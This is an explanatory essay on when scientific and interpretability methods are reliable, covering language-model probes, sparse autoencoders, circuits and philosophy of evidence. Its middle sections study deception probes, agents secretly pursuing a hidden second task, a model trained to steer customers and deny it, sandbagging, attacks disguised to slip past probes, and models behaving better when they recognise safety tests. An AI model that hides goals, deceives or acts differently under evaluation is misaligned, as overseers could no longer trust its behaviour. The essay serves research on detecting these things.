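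These networks contain attention heads, parts that assign different weights to different tokens. On familiar strings, some heads distinguished places where too many brackets had closed from places where they hadn't. Among networks with two or three layers, 96% of those with such a head mostly followed the nesting rule on the new strings. Lacking such a head was weaker evidence that a network didn't follow the rule, because about a third of the networks that did follow it had no such head.

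Li, Kaufmann and colleagues then made the heads weight every token equally. This weakened the nesting rule in networks with one kind of head but strengthened it in networks with another kind. The second kind of head predicted that a network would follow the rule, even though the head itself weakened it. In a separate task, 79 language models turned statements into questions. A different head also predicted which rule these models followed, but disabling it changed almost nothing.

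Prediction therefore doesn't always need causal evidence. A falling barometer helps to forecast a storm without causing it, but it wouldn't help anyone stop the storm. Similarly, an engineer who strengthened the second kind of head to encourage nesting would probably get less nesting.

A correlation can also weaken or disappear when conditions change. For networks whose training settings, such as the number of layers, had appeared in earlier examples, the heads predicted the rule with an area under the ROC curve of 0.85, compared with 0.95 for the settings alone. For networks with new settings, the heads were the better predictor, but their score still fell to 0.73, while the score for the settings fell to 0.54, close to guessing.

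In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) predicted whether language models would answer correctly, using internal variables whose values changed the answer in the expected way when swapped between inputs. On familiar questions, these variables predicted correct answers about as well as the model's own confidence did. On altered questions, such as those with prices in lira instead of dollars, their best method improved the average area under the ROC curve by about 14% over earlier methods. That is a good reason to look for causes when conditions are likely to change, though the bracket networks show that a prediction can succeed without them.

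### Probes as alarms

AI companies also use probes to flag harmful requests. Running a probe takes little computation because the model has already calculated the activity it reads. A probe for this purpose doesn't have to show how the model computes its answer, but it does have to work in the situations where it will be used. In the toy network, a probe for *b* would detect *b* perfectly, even though the output doesn't depend on *b*.

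In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) tested probes meant to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They trained most of the probes on short prompts, then tested them on prompts of up to about a million tokens and on attacks that another model had disguised inside stories. Their findings informed the probes that Google now uses in Gemini.

| Probe | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Disguised attacks missed | False alarms on ordinary long prompts |
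|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, averaged over the prompt | 14% | 99% | 48% | 0.5% |
| Attention, weighted average | 10% | 88% | 43% | 0% |
| Highest-scoring tokens | 10% | 0% | 39% | 82% |
| Highest-scoring stretch of ten tokens | 9% | 3% | 42% | 1.2% |

A harmful sentence hardly changes a probe's average score over hundreds of thousands of harmless tokens. Taking the highest score instead solves this problem but gives harmless text more chances to be flagged by mistake, and one such probe flagged most ordinary long prompts. The researchers chose the probe in the last row, which did well on both kinds of long prompt but still missed many disguised attacks. In a test using only short prompts, all four probes would have seemed about equally good at catching attacks.

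Probes for deception have similar problems. *Rift* (2026) reports a probe that learned to recognise lies about one subject (geography, science or history) and then scored perfectly on the other two, but cautions that the lies shared a template, which the probe may have learned to recognise. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) cites work by Kumar in which changing only the writing style reduced probes' accuracy to chance, while training on varied styles restored nearly perfect detection. The information was still in the model, but the original probes had learned a way of reading it that failed when the style changed.

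*One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) compared 2,000 deception probes and found that the wording of the system prompt (the model's standing instructions) explained 70.6% of the variation in their performance. Probes matched to one kind of deception did much better than any single probe did across all kinds. In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, Yoo and Skapars (2026) improved transfer to new situations by restricting a probe to a few directions that seemed to express deception in general. On reports about insider trading, this closed 78% of the gap to a probe trained on that situation, but on sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms, it closed only 25%.

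Training probes on more varied data has produced much stronger results. Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, trained probes on about 150,000 conversations, half of which contained a statement that contradicted something established earlier. They tested the probes on AI agents that were secretly carrying out a second task alongside the one the user had asked for. After each step, they added a question about whether the agent had done anything it shouldn't have, and compared the probe's scores for the answers "No" and "Yes". The best probe had an area under the ROC curve of 0.987, slightly better than the strongest monitor that read only the agent's actions.

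The same group trained a model to steer business customers towards a fictional company and to deny doing so. A probe flagged 94% of these false denials and 2% of honest ones. When its instructions described the customer as a free user, the model behaved normally, and the probe flagged only 2% of its denials. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the model's persona for free users may in some sense "believe" that it has no hidden goal. If so, the probe correctly indicated that the model was not knowingly stating a falsehood, but it would have misled an auditor who used it to check whether the model had a hidden goal.

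### Rare events and false alarms

An accurate alarm can still be wrong most of the time if the thing it detects is rare. Suppose a probe catches 95% of harmful requests and gives a false alarm for 1% of harmless ones, and that one request in 10,000 is harmful. In a million requests:

- 100 are harmful, and the probe flags 95 of them.
- 999,900 are harmless, and the probe flags 9,999 of them.

Only 95 of the 10,094 alarms are real, or about one in a hundred. The same arithmetic makes reverse inference from brain scans unreliable. For half of the alarms to be real, the false alarm rate would have to fall to about one in 10,500. Kramár and colleagues allowed for this when they set their thresholds by giving false alarms on ordinary prompts ten times as much weight as missed attacks.

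The problem is worse for agents because a monitor may check every step they take. If each step has a 1% chance of a false alarm and the errors are independent, an honest agent that takes 100 steps has a 63% chance of setting off at least one.

As with tumour screening, whether one real case per hundred alarms is good enough depends on what follows an alarm. If the company blocks every flagged request, it will turn away about 105 harmless users for each harmful one. If it sends the flagged requests to a second check, the probe has reduced a million requests to about 10,000 while keeping 95 of the 100 harmful ones. A second check with the same error rates, and errors independent of the probe's, would flag about 90 harmful requests and 100 harmless ones, so nearly half of the final alarms would be real.

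Kramár and colleagues tested a similar combination, in which a probe classified the clear cases and sent about 8% of prompts to a larger language model. The pair made fewer errors than either did alone. But the mistakes of two such checks may not be independent. The probe wrongly flagged 0.7% of ordinary short prompts and 6.7% of harmless questions about computer security. Gemini 2.5 Flash, one of the language models, wrongly flagged 0.3% and 14%. If both tend to flag the same security questions, the second check will remove fewer false alarms than the calculation suggests.

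## Features and circuits in neural networks: explanations that also appear in random networks

To train a probe, researchers must choose a property in advance, such as part of speech. With other methods, they look for whatever a network represents, or for the parts of it that produce an output. As with probes, one way to check the results is to repeat the analysis on a network with random weights (a random-network control). Several popular methods still give plausible explanations of random networks, which have learned nothing. How much this matters depends on what the explanation is used for.

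### Attribution maps

An attribution map shows which parts of an input affected a network's output. The method takes a network, one input (say, a photograph) and one output (say, the network's score for "dog"), and returns a number for each pixel, usually displayed as a heat map. One simple version multiplies each pixel's brightness by how quickly the score changes as that pixel gets brighter. The map covers only one photograph, so it doesn't show which pixels would matter in another. It also doesn't show how the network combines the pixels.

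In 2018 Adebayo and colleagues found that attribution maps can still look plausible after researchers randomise the network's weights. This can happen when a method multiplies each pixel's score by its brightness. In an image of a white 7 on a black background, if black pixels have a brightness of 0, they score 0 whatever the weights are, so only the strokes of the 7 can light up. An untrained network would produce the same outline, so the outline does not show that a network has learned to look at the digit.

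A map that highlights the right object is therefore poor evidence that the network has learned to recognise it. The map may still be accurate, because even a random network's score depends on some pixels more than others. A researcher can test its accuracy by changing the highlighted pixels and checking whether the score changes as the map predicts. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* notes another way maps can fail, citing Dombrowski and colleagues, who altered inputs so that the map changed arbitrarily while the network's output stayed the same.

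### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder is a small extra network that describes another network's activity as a combination of a few "features" from a long list. Its input is the list of numbers in one layer. Its output is a much longer list, with one number for each feature, nearly all of them zero. *Beyond Black Boxes* (2025) used a common version on a network trained on neural recordings. If *x* is the layer's activity and *b* is a list of offsets, the calculation has three steps:

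1. Multiply *x* − *b* by a table of weights to get a score for every feature.
2. Keep the *k* highest scores and set the rest to zero.
3. Multiply the result by a second table of weights and add *b*, which gives a reconstruction of *x*.

Training adjusts the weights to make the squared difference between *x* and its reconstruction as small as possible.

Suppose the activity is (3, 4) and the features are the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The activity is exactly 3 times the first direction plus 4 times the second, but it is also 5 times the third. An autoencoder limited to one feature can reconstruct the activity exactly only with the third direction, but one allowed two features can use either description. An accurate reconstruction therefore can't show which directions the network uses.

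An autoencoder may produce many thousands of features, so researchers often have a language model read passages in which a feature was active and write a short description of the feature. To check the description, a language model reads passages with some tokens marked and decides, using only the description, whether the marks show where the feature was active. The area under the ROC curve measures how well the description predicts the feature's activity, but not whether the network learned the feature or uses it.

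Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested whether these scores could distinguish trained language models from random ones. They used Pythia, a family of models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights. Most of their autoencoders had 64 times as many features as the layer had numbers (262,144 features for a layer of 4,096 numbers), and 32 features could be active at once. They scored 100 features from each autoencoder. The table shows the results for the largest model.

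| Version of the model | What was different | Description scores |
|---|---|---|
| Trained | Nothing | Well above chance |
| Untrained | It had its original starting weights | Similar to trained |
| Fully randomised | Noise with the same average and spread replaced all the weights | Similar to trained |
| Partly randomised | The same, but the tables that turn tokens into numbers and back were kept | Similar to trained |
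| Control | The weights were trained, but each token got new random numbers every time it appeared | Near chance |

The control suggests why the random models scored so well. In a random model, the word "cat" still enters as the same list of numbers each time, and the random layers preserve much of the difference between it and other words. An autoencoder can therefore find a feature that is active on "cat", and the description "the word cat" will be correct. In the control, "cat" had no consistent list of numbers, so such a feature had nothing to respond to.

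Heap and colleagues also used entropy to measure how widely each feature's activity was spread across tokens. A feature that responds to one token has an entropy of 0 bits, and one that responds equally to eight tokens has an entropy of 3 bits. In trained models, entropy rose in later layers, which fits the idea that later features are more abstract. In randomised models, the features mostly kept responding to one or a few tokens. The description scores had not shown this difference. However, high entropy doesn't prove abstraction, because the control had high entropy throughout.

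The study shows that a good average score isn't enough to conclude that an autoencoder has found something the model learned. Heap and colleagues say that autoencoders may still find more in trained models than in random ones. The scores also differed in some cases. In the smallest Pythia models, the random versions scored noticeably lower, and Bricken and colleagues had earlier found that such scores distinguished trained one-layer models from random ones.

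### Circuits

A circuit is a subset of a network's parts and connections that can produce some behaviour by itself. To find one, researchers choose a behaviour and a set of inputs, switch off parts of the network, and keep the ones that seem to matter. They can then measure the circuit's error, the share of inputs on which its output differs from the whole network's. A circuit with no error is enough to produce the behaviour on those inputs, but this doesn't show what each of its parts does.

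Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, tested whether these methods single out one explanation. They trained tiny networks on logical operations such as XOR, which gives 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. One network, with two hidden layers of three neurons each, was small enough for them to check every possible circuit, and they found 85 that computed XOR without error. They then looked for ways to read each circuit's neurons as logical operations, such as "and" or "or", that were consistent with the neurons' activity. They found 45,543 such readings, an average of about 536 per circuit.

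They also worked in the other direction, starting with two different algorithms for XOR and looking for places in the network that behaved like the algorithms' intermediate steps. Both fitted perfectly, and there were 159 ways of matching them to the network.

The problem was worse in larger networks. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons each to five, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000. Training one network on several operations at once reduced the number, but only up to about four operations. In a bigger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits. Nobody can run the same exhaustive search on large language models, so the numbers for those models are unknown.

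All of these networks were trained. For random networks, Méloux and colleagues report only that those that happened to compute a logical operation also had several explanations. Such a network really does compute the operation, so this isn't a false discovery like the response in the dead salmon. The study refutes the assumption that a circuit with no error must be the only one. Each of the 85 circuits computes XOR, so an engineer who wanted a smaller network could use any of them, but someone who wanted to know how the full network computes XOR couldn't choose between them on this evidence.

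### Matching an algorithm to a network

Researchers can also test a proposed algorithm by swapping activity between inputs:

1. They choose an intermediate step in the algorithm and guess which part of the network's activity represents it.
2. They run the network on one input and save that activity.
3. They run the network on a second input, but insert the saved activity.
4. They check whether the output is what the algorithm would give if its intermediate step had been swapped in the same way.

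The share of correct outputs is called the interchange intervention accuracy. Because many neurons may jointly represent one step, researchers usually train a reversible map that gathers the relevant activity into a few numbers, swap those numbers, and then reverse the map. The map is normally linear, such as a rotation.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that if the map can be any reversible function, then under fairly weak assumptions any algorithm for a task can be matched perfectly to any network that does the task. One assumption is that different inputs always produce different activity, so no information about the input is lost.

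*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* cites this as a proof about random networks, but the theorem assumes that the network can do the task. The evidence about random networks comes from experiments by Sutter and colleagues. In one, Pythia models had to name the recipient in sentences where one of two named people gives something to the other. With a flexible non-linear map, the swaps were 100% accurate in random models of every size. In a separate test on a small random network, where the task was to compare lists of numbers, the accuracy was over 80%.

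The non-linear map itself produced much of the accuracy, like the probe with 1,000 hidden units that could memorise random tags. Two results support this explanation. A linear map came close to perfect accuracy only in the fully trained model, and its accuracy rose roughly as the model's own did. The non-linear map also failed when the test sentences used names that hadn't appeared in its training.

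High accuracy with a very flexible map is therefore no evidence that a network follows the proposed algorithm. Results from linear maps still provide some evidence if the network stores the relevant information linearly, but Sutter and colleagues could not establish that it does. Their linear maps were also sometimes more accurate than the network itself, so even a linear map may contribute something that is not in the network.

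### Two pathways that do the same job

A toy network from *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* shows why one behaviour can have several explanations. The input *X* is 0 or 1. Two parts, *A* and *B*, each copy *X*, and the output is 1 if either is 1, so the output always equals *X*.

Neither *A* nor *B* is necessary, because each still carries the input to the output when the other is off. Each is sufficient, because the network works with either one alone. A researcher who kept only the necessary parts would be left with an empty circuit, which always outputs 0. One who stopped at the first sufficient part would report *A* or *B*, depending on which they tried first.

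McGrath and colleagues found that switching off a part of a language model that seemed important often didn't change the model's behaviour, because other parts compensated. They called this the hydra effect.

### Queries, explanations and error

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, which first appeared in December 2025 and has since been revised, proposes that researchers define an interpretability task by three things:

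- the queries the explanation has to answer, and how much each one counts
- the kinds of explanation they will allow
- the measure of error.

The best explanation is the one with the lowest average error. If only one explanation achieves this, the task is identifiable, meaning the evidence singles out one answer.

In the toy network, the allowed explanations are the four circuits. Each circuit treats any part it leaves out as stuck at 0. Suppose *X* is 0 half the time and 1 half the time. A researcher could query only the network's ordinary output, or could make five equally weighted queries: the ordinary output, and the output after forcing *A* to 0, *A* to 1, *B* to 0 or *B* to 1.

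| Circuit | Error, ordinary output only | Error, all five queries |
|---|---|---|
| Neither part | 50% | 70% |
| *A* only | 0% | 20% |
| *B* only | 0% | 20% |
| *A* and *B* | 0% | 0% |

Three circuits tie on the single query. Preferring the simplest explanation removes the circuit with both parts, which is the accurate description of the network, and still leaves *A* and *B* tied. The additional queries break the tie. If *X* is 0 and the researcher forces *B* to 1, the network outputs 1, but the circuit with only *A* predicts 0. If *X* is 1 and the researcher forces *A* to 0, the network still outputs 1 because of *B*, but the circuit with only *A* again predicts 0.

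Asking fewer queries can't make an explanation more unique. The circuit with both parts answers all five queries correctly, so it will answer any selection of them correctly too. Dropping a query can never eliminate it, but may let other circuits tie with it, as dropping the four forced queries does here. (This argument requires at least one allowed explanation to be perfect. If all of them make mistakes, changing the queries can change which one is best.)

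Researchers can also get a unique answer by allowing fewer explanations. Someone who compared only the circuits "neither part" and "*A* only" would find that one was clearly better, but only because *B* was left out. The researcher should report that omission as an assumption.

### Four kinds of failure

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* distinguishes four ways in which an explanation can fail:

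- **Estimation error.** The result depends on chance or on details such as the random starting point, as when researchers test thousands of voxels without a correction.
- **Misspecification.** None of the allowed explanations fits well. A linear map, for example, may miss information that a network stores non-linearly.
- **Non-identifiability.** Several incompatible explanations fit equally well, like the 85 circuits for XOR.
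- **Mismatch.** The quantity measured isn't the one the claim is about. A description score measures how predictable a feature is, but someone may use it to claim that the model learned the feature.

More data alone helps only with the first of these. A random-network control is most useful against mismatch, because it shows how high the score would be if the model had learned nothing. Researchers can turn this control into a statistical test by running the analysis on many random copies. If the trained network scores higher than all 100 random copies, the *p*-value is 1/101, or about 0.01. With 20 copies, the lowest possible *p*-value is 1/21, or about 0.048.

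The paper applied this test to probes that classified film reviews as positive or negative. Probes on every layer of BERT beat guessing by a wide margin, but none was significantly better than probes on random copies of BERT.

The right control depends on the question. In another of the paper's tests, probes predicted the latitude and longitude of places from a Pythia model's activity when it read their names. The model's initial list of numbers for each token accounted for about 45% of the variation in location. The figure fell to about 38% after random layers processed those numbers, while the trained model's last layers did significantly better than 38%. Only the comparison with random layers shows that the trained layers contributed anything.

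Random-network controls cannot solve non-identifiability, because even if all 85 XOR circuits did better than every circuit in every random network, there would still be 85 candidate explanations to choose between.

### Realists and engineers

Some researchers are realists about explanations, meaning they think a network implements a particular algorithm whether or not anyone has found it. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) gives a mathematical account of how a simple algorithm can describe a complicated network, partly to avoid "just-so" stories unconnected to the model's workings. A realist could object that if many explanations pass the tests, this shows only that the tests are weak.

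*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* replies that it doesn't need to deny realism. Anyone who wants to find the true algorithm needs evidence that singles it out, so identifiability matters to realists most of all. This seems right, and the toy network shows that the two positions are compatible, since there is a fact about how it works and the five queries reveal it. In practice, though, nobody knows in advance which queries would reveal how a large model works, because some duplicate pathways may operate only in certain contexts.

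Engineers also object that an explanation may not need to be the only one if it helps them fix or control a model. The paper largely agrees but argues that tests of usefulness also need controls and estimates of uncertainty. For example, if strengthening a feature seems to improve a model's answers, an engineer should check that strengthening a random feature doesn't improve them just as much. But for a feature used only to flag harmful requests, a filter that needs less compute is a better comparison than a random network.

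Another worry is that researchers could choose the queries and allowed explanations to favour the explanation they prefer. The paper acknowledges that its framework can't prevent this and recommends only that researchers report their choices. It also exempts exploratory work, which is meant to suggest hypotheses rather than test them.

### Explanations as a way to evaluate models

In *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue that explanations could help evaluate models if they met three standards. An explanation's claims should be falsifiable, meaning that a test could prove them wrong. They should be reproducible, with the same mechanism appearing across repeated runs and in new kinds of input. They should also predict failures that nobody has seen yet.

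Current methods meet these standards to different degrees. Lee and colleagues cite Leavitt and Morcos, who argued that heat maps often build intuition without providing a falsifiable claim. Methods that intervene on a network do better because they predict what a change will do. However, the features they identify often affect several behaviours at once, or affect similar inputs differently.

Concept bottleneck models make a network base its answer on concepts that experts have labelled, such as visible signs of disease. Koh and colleagues reported that predictions about knee arthritis from X-rays improved significantly when experts corrected the model during use. But the labels don't transfer easily to other tasks. Sparse autoencoders need no labels, but their features may not carry over either. Lee and colleagues describe a feature for refusing requests, found using chat conversations,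 that failed to generalise when the same model read ordinary web text.

They also give an example of an ambiguous explanation. A model translates "the doctor" into Spanish as "el doctor", the masculine form, and one neuron determines that choice. Suppose that in the data used to study the neuron, every doctor is a man and every man is a doctor. The neuron could be detecting doctors, which would mean the model assumes doctors are men, or it could be detecting men and just expressing a gender stated in the text. Both explanations make the same predictions on that data, however much of it there is. Sentences about female doctors and male teachers would distinguish them.

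### Features as evidence that a model recognises a test

The same ambiguities arise when a developer uses internal features to assess a model before release. A model that recognises a safety test might behave better in it than in ordinary use, so the developer may look for a feature that indicates the model has recognised a test. Suppose (with invented figures) that the developer finds a feature described as "this situation is a test", which is active in 80 of 100 staged safety tests and 5 of 100 ordinary conversations.

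This shows that the feature distinguishes these tests from these conversations. It is weaker evidence that the model recognises tests as tests, because staged tests may have other things in common, such as fictional companies or unusually neat moral dilemmas. The developer could check whether the feature is also active in short stories and in real conversations about similar dilemmas. If a copy of the model with random weights had a feature that separated the two sets equally well, the wording alone could explain the difference.

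Next, the developer suppresses the feature and runs the tests again. Harmful actions rise from 2 in 100 tests to 12, while suppressing random features of similar strength leaves them at 2 or 3. This is good evidence that the feature affects how the model behaves in these tests. It doesn't show that the model would act harmfully 12% of the time in real use, because real situations differ from the tests and the feature may also make the model more cautious in general.

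A negative result would be harder to interpret. If suppressing the feature had changed nothing, the model might still have been behaving well because it recognised the tests, with another feature carrying the same information, as *B* did when *A* was off. Similarly, if the feature had been inactive in every test, this would be evidence that the model hadn't recognised the tests only if the developer had already shown that the feature is reliably active when the model recognises one. The developer could check this by telling the model that it is being tested, but a feature that responds to an explicit announcement might still stay inactive when the model works out for itself that it is being tested.

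## Whether reliability belongs to the method or to its use

All seven cases involve a method that answers one question well and another badly, but the reasons differ.

| Method | What its reliability depends on | A question it answers well | A question it answers badly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Micrographs of chemically fixed bacteria | What the preparation changed | Is there a membrane around the DNA? | Are there mesosomes? |
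| A blurred spot under a light microscope | Which quantity the user wants | Where is the molecule? | How far apart are two molecules? |
| A gamma camera with wide holes | How much blur matters compared with noise | Is there a faint spot? | Is it one spot or two? |
| An image restored by a neural network | Which details came from training | Where are the familiar structures? | Is there an unfamiliar one? |
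| The flanker task | How much people differ | Do conflicting arrows slow people down? | Whom do they slow down most? |
| A probe in a language model | Whether the model uses what the probe reads | Is the property readable? | Does the model rely on it? |
| A circuit in a neural network | How many other explanations fit | Can these parts produce the behaviour? | Is this how the whole network does it? |

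Some of these reasons concern the method itself, as when the gamma camera's wide holes make it poor at separating spots. Others concern the people or things it is used on. The flanker task ranks people badly when the arrows slow everyone by similar amounts, and it would do better with a more varied group. So it isn't obvious whether reliability is a property of the method or of a particular use of it, and philosophers, psychologists and courts have all argued about this.

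### Is reliability an empirical matter?

Bogen and Woodward (1993), in *Evading the IRS*, argued that whether data support a hypothesis depends on what caused the data and on the kinds of error to which the process that produced them is prone. "IRS" is their name for the view they reject, that evidence consists of inferential relations among sentences. On that view, a philosopher can work out whether an observation supports a hypothesis by studying the logic of the sentences that describe them.

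A puzzle from the philosopher Carl Hempel illustrates the difference. "All ravens are black" is logically equivalent to "everything that isn't black isn't a raven". A white shoe fits the second sentence, so by logic alone it seems to support the claim about ravens. But how the observer found the shoe matters. Someone who searches a shoe cupboard would find no white ravens even if the world were full of them, so the search doesn't test the claim. Mayo also complains that logical accounts leave no room for error rates and require information scientists seldom have, such as a complete list of possible hypotheses.

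For Bogen and Woodward, a process is generally reliable if it is very likely to distinguish correctly between the relevant alternatives, and whether it does so is "always an empirical matter". Woodward (2000) explains in *Data, Phenomena, and Reliability* that data are good evidence, roughly, if investigators would have reached a different conclusion had the phenomenon been different, a test that Hertz's electrometer failed.

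Peschard objects that a procedure is reliable only with respect to a claim, and that someone may have to decide which data bear on the claim before any experiment can test the procedure. Peschard calls this decision a judgement of relevance. For example, suppose someone claims that violent crime hasn't risen in the Canadian province of Nova Scotia, and the figures (invented here) are as follows.

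| | Last year | This year |
|---|---|---|
| Outdoor assaults | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Domestic violence | 400 | 600 |
| Total | 1,400 | 1,600 |

Counting only outdoor assaults shows no rise, while counting domestic violence as well shows a rise of about 14%. If domestic violence counts as violent crime, the first procedure is unreliable for judging whether violent crime rose, because it would show no rise however much domestic violence increased. If domestic violence doesn't count, the first procedure may be fine. Evidence about the harm domestic violence does is relevant to whether it should count, but somebody still has to decide whether that harm is reason enough.

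The article on Nova Scotia that Peschard quotes also raises a different problem, because it attributes much of the rise in the official rate to people reporting a larger share of crimes. If there are 1,000 assaults every year and the share that victims report goes from 40% to 50%, the official count rises by a quarter with no change in violence. A survey of victims could detect this ordinary empirical fault, but it could not establish whether domestic violence ought to count.

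Peschard uses an example from particle physics to argue that physicists, like social scientists, have to make such decisions. From about 1927 to 1957, physicists believed that nature conserves parity, which means roughly that the mirror image of any physical process is equally possible. Experiments on strong and electromagnetic interactions supported this with high accuracy. Then Tsung-Dao Lee and Chen-Ning Yang found, to their surprise, that weak interactions, which cause some kinds of radioactive decay, provided no evidence for it. Later experiments showed that weak interactions violate parity.

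The earlier experiments measured what physicists meant them to measure, and their results still stand. But they were unreliable evidence that parity is always conserved, because they would have come out the same whether or not weak interactions conserved it.

Peschard concludes that reliability was an empirical matter here, although the case looks just like the crime example. Everyone agreed that "parity is conserved" meant conserved in all interactions, so the claim determined what the experiments had to cover, and physicists only had to check whether they had covered it. The disagreement over receptive fields shows that having a theory isn't always enough to settle what experiments have to cover. In Peschard's final account, reliability is strictly empirical only when people can read the claim as one about what a specified procedure would find.

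Peschard suggests that Bogen and Woodward may have had only such claims in mind. Their definition fits this reading, since it takes the relevant alternatives as given. If so, the two sides disagree less than they seem to. How often a procedure correctly answers "Has violent crime, including domestic violence, risen?" is a matter of fact, but "Has violent crime risen?" is ambiguous until someone judges whether domestic violence is relevant.

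Peschard notes the further objection that investigators also use judgement when they choose which sources of error to check. But this choice affects how much evidence they have that a procedure is reliable, not how reliable it is. If stray neutrons had produced all the candidate events at CERN, the physicists would have been wrong about neutral currents even if nobody had thought of neutrons.

*Phenomena and Patterns in Data Sets* (McAllister 1997) takes a more radical position. It argues that phenomena can't be both independent of investigators and correspond to patterns in data, as Bogen and Woodward describe them, because every data set contains infinitely many patterns that qualify equally as phenomena. A temperature record from London, for example, contains a daily cycle, a yearly cycle and perhaps a slow trend, and each is noise to someone studying another. But an investigator's choice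 of pattern doesn't determine whether that pattern will continue. Next July will very probably be warmer than next January whichever cycle they study, while a striking pattern picked out of noise, as Weber's critics thought his was, will probably not recur.

### Adequacy for a purpose

Bokulich and Parker include the purpose in their definition of adequate data, and they distinguish two senses of adequacy. Data are adequate in an instance if using them in a particular way on that occasion would achieve the purpose. They are adequate given resources if the user has what is needed to achieve the purpose with them in some way. The year of rain gauge readings was adequate in that instance for a tolerance of 10%, and it could be adequate given resources for a tolerance of 5% if the user also had good wind records.

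The distinction also matters when the question is which of two days was wetter. Suppose 20 mm of rain falls on a windy Monday and 18 mm on a calm Tuesday, and the gauge loses 15% in wind and 4% in calm weather. It will hold 17.0 mm on Monday and 17.3 mm on Tuesday, so Tuesday will appear wetter. A meteorologist with wind records can recover the right order by dividing the readings by 0.85 and 0.96. The same readings are inadequate for ranking the days if a colleague has no wind records.

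A tool can succeed in one instance by luck. Parker (2020), in *Model Evaluation*, gives the example of a climate scientist who correctly concludes that greenhouse gases caused most of the warming since 1950. The scientist's model was adequate in that instance, even if the same approach would often give wrong answers about other changes in the climate. Parker therefore defines another sense of adequacy, closer to reliability, in which a tool is adequate for a type of use if people who use it that way are very likely to achieve their purpose.

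Parker illustrates this with a computer model that predicts whether a hurricane will raise the sea to hazardous levels at particular places on the US coast within 48 hours. The developers want it to work in a climate like today's, for forecasters at the National Hurricane Center who follow a set procedure and have working computers. If any of these conditions changed, the model might no longer be adequate, even with the same equations.

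The parts of a use, such as a model and its input data, can also interact. A simplification in a weather model may amplify errors in the data that forecasters feed into it, so the model predicts badly when they estimate those data one way and well when they estimate them another way. Similarly, when the scientist replaced one of the radiometric dates with a more accurate one, the comparison got worse.

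Adequacy can depend on more than accuracy. In a study that Parker describes, Haasnoot and colleagues wanted to compare water policies for the Rhine delta up to the end of the century. Their model had to be accurate enough, and fast enough to test many policies within a five-year programme. A slower model could have been more accurate but less useful. They also valued a model that the people affected could understand and explore. Lusk and Elliott (2022) argue that assessing adequacy for a purpose involves more than considerations of truth and evidence. They think this could partly reconcile people who want to keep values out of scientific assessment with people who don't.

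Accuracy still matters. Bokulich and Parker accept that data with high accuracy, precision and resolution will usually suit many purposes. This may be why people talk as if reliability belonged to the method. A gauge that lost no rain would be better for almost any question about rainfall, so its owner would seldom need to say which question it was for.

### When the producers don't know the purpose

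*A challenge for adequacy-for-purpose views of data modeling* (Wallis, 2026) argues that adequacy for a purpose can be a poor way to evaluate data when one group generates them and another uses them. Its example comes from research on microbiomes, the communities of microbes in places such as the gut or soil. Researchers sequence the DNA in a sample, process the sequences on a computer, and often deposit the results for others to use.

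This can cause trouble. Suppose a laboratory that studies common gut bacteria finds 200 apparent species in a sample. It discards the 40 that appear only once, because many may be sequencing errors, and deposits a list of the other 160. An ecologist later uses the list to estimate how many species the gut contains, including those the sequencing missed. A standard formula, Chao1, adds *a*²/(2*b*) to the number of species found, where *a* is the number that appear once and *b* the number that appear twice. If *b* is 20, the original data give an estimate of 200 + 40²/40, or 240 species. In the deposited list *a* is zero, so the estimate is 160.

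The laboratory's decision was sensible for its own purpose. Which estimate is closer to the truth depends on how many of the 40 were errors, and nobody can tell that from the list alone. It might be hard even with the original sequences. *Beyond the microscope*, a paper on measuring microbial diversity, describes the "real-world" value as nearly impossible to assess.

The ecologist's problem is an example of how adequacy depends on purpose, so it doesn't refute that view. But it is a good reason not to expect producers to certify their data as adequate for uses they can't foresee. They can still do a lot without knowing those uses. Woodward distinguishes simple mistakes in data, such as misreading a dial or swapping two digits, from subtler errors in conclusions about phenomena, such as overlooking a confounding factor. A laboratory can check for the simple mistakes. It can also keep the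 original sequences and record exactly how it processed them, so that later users can look for the subtler errors.

Keenum and colleagues (2025), who generate genomic data themselves, accept responsibility for making such data reusable. But *A cost and community perspective on the barriers to microbiome data reuse* (2025) surveyed more than 700 microbiome researchers and found that problems with records and processing hindered many of them in reusing data.

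### Psychological tests and expert witnesses

Psychologists have a similar dispute about validity, which roughly means whether a test measures what its users think it measures. Denny Borsboom, Gideon Mellenbergh and Jaap van Heerden treat validity as a property of the test in *The Concept of Validity* (2004). They hold that a test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in the scores. A mercury thermometer is valid for measuring temperature because temperature exists and makes the mercury expand.

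Michael Kane (2013), in *Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores*, holds that what people validate is an interpretation or use of the scores, and that they need to justify every step it relies on. Suppose a college uses a 30-question algebra test to decide which students can skip an introductory course. It is relying on four assumptions:

1. The marks correctly reflect each student's answers.
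2. Students would get about the same marks on 30 other questions of the same kind.
3. Students with high marks can do the algebra that later courses require.
4. Students above the pass mark are better off skipping the introductory course than taking it.

The first three could be true and the fourth false if the introductory course also teaches geometry. The test would then be a good measure of algebra but a bad way to decide who skips the course.

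Borsboom and colleagues are right that misusing a test's scores doesn't change what the test measures. But a test can meet their definition of validity and still answer a question badly. When a task slows everyone by similar amounts, true differences between people cause differences in their scores, but the scores still often rank two people in the wrong order. Borsboom and colleagues would treat this as a problem of reliability, separate from validity. Their definition also depends on the question, since a test can be valid only for measuring a particular attribute. Kane's account adds the decision people want to make and the conditions in which they make it.

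The main American standards for educational and psychological testing, last revised in 2014, support Kane's view. They define validity as how well evidence and theory support the interpretation of scores for a proposed use.

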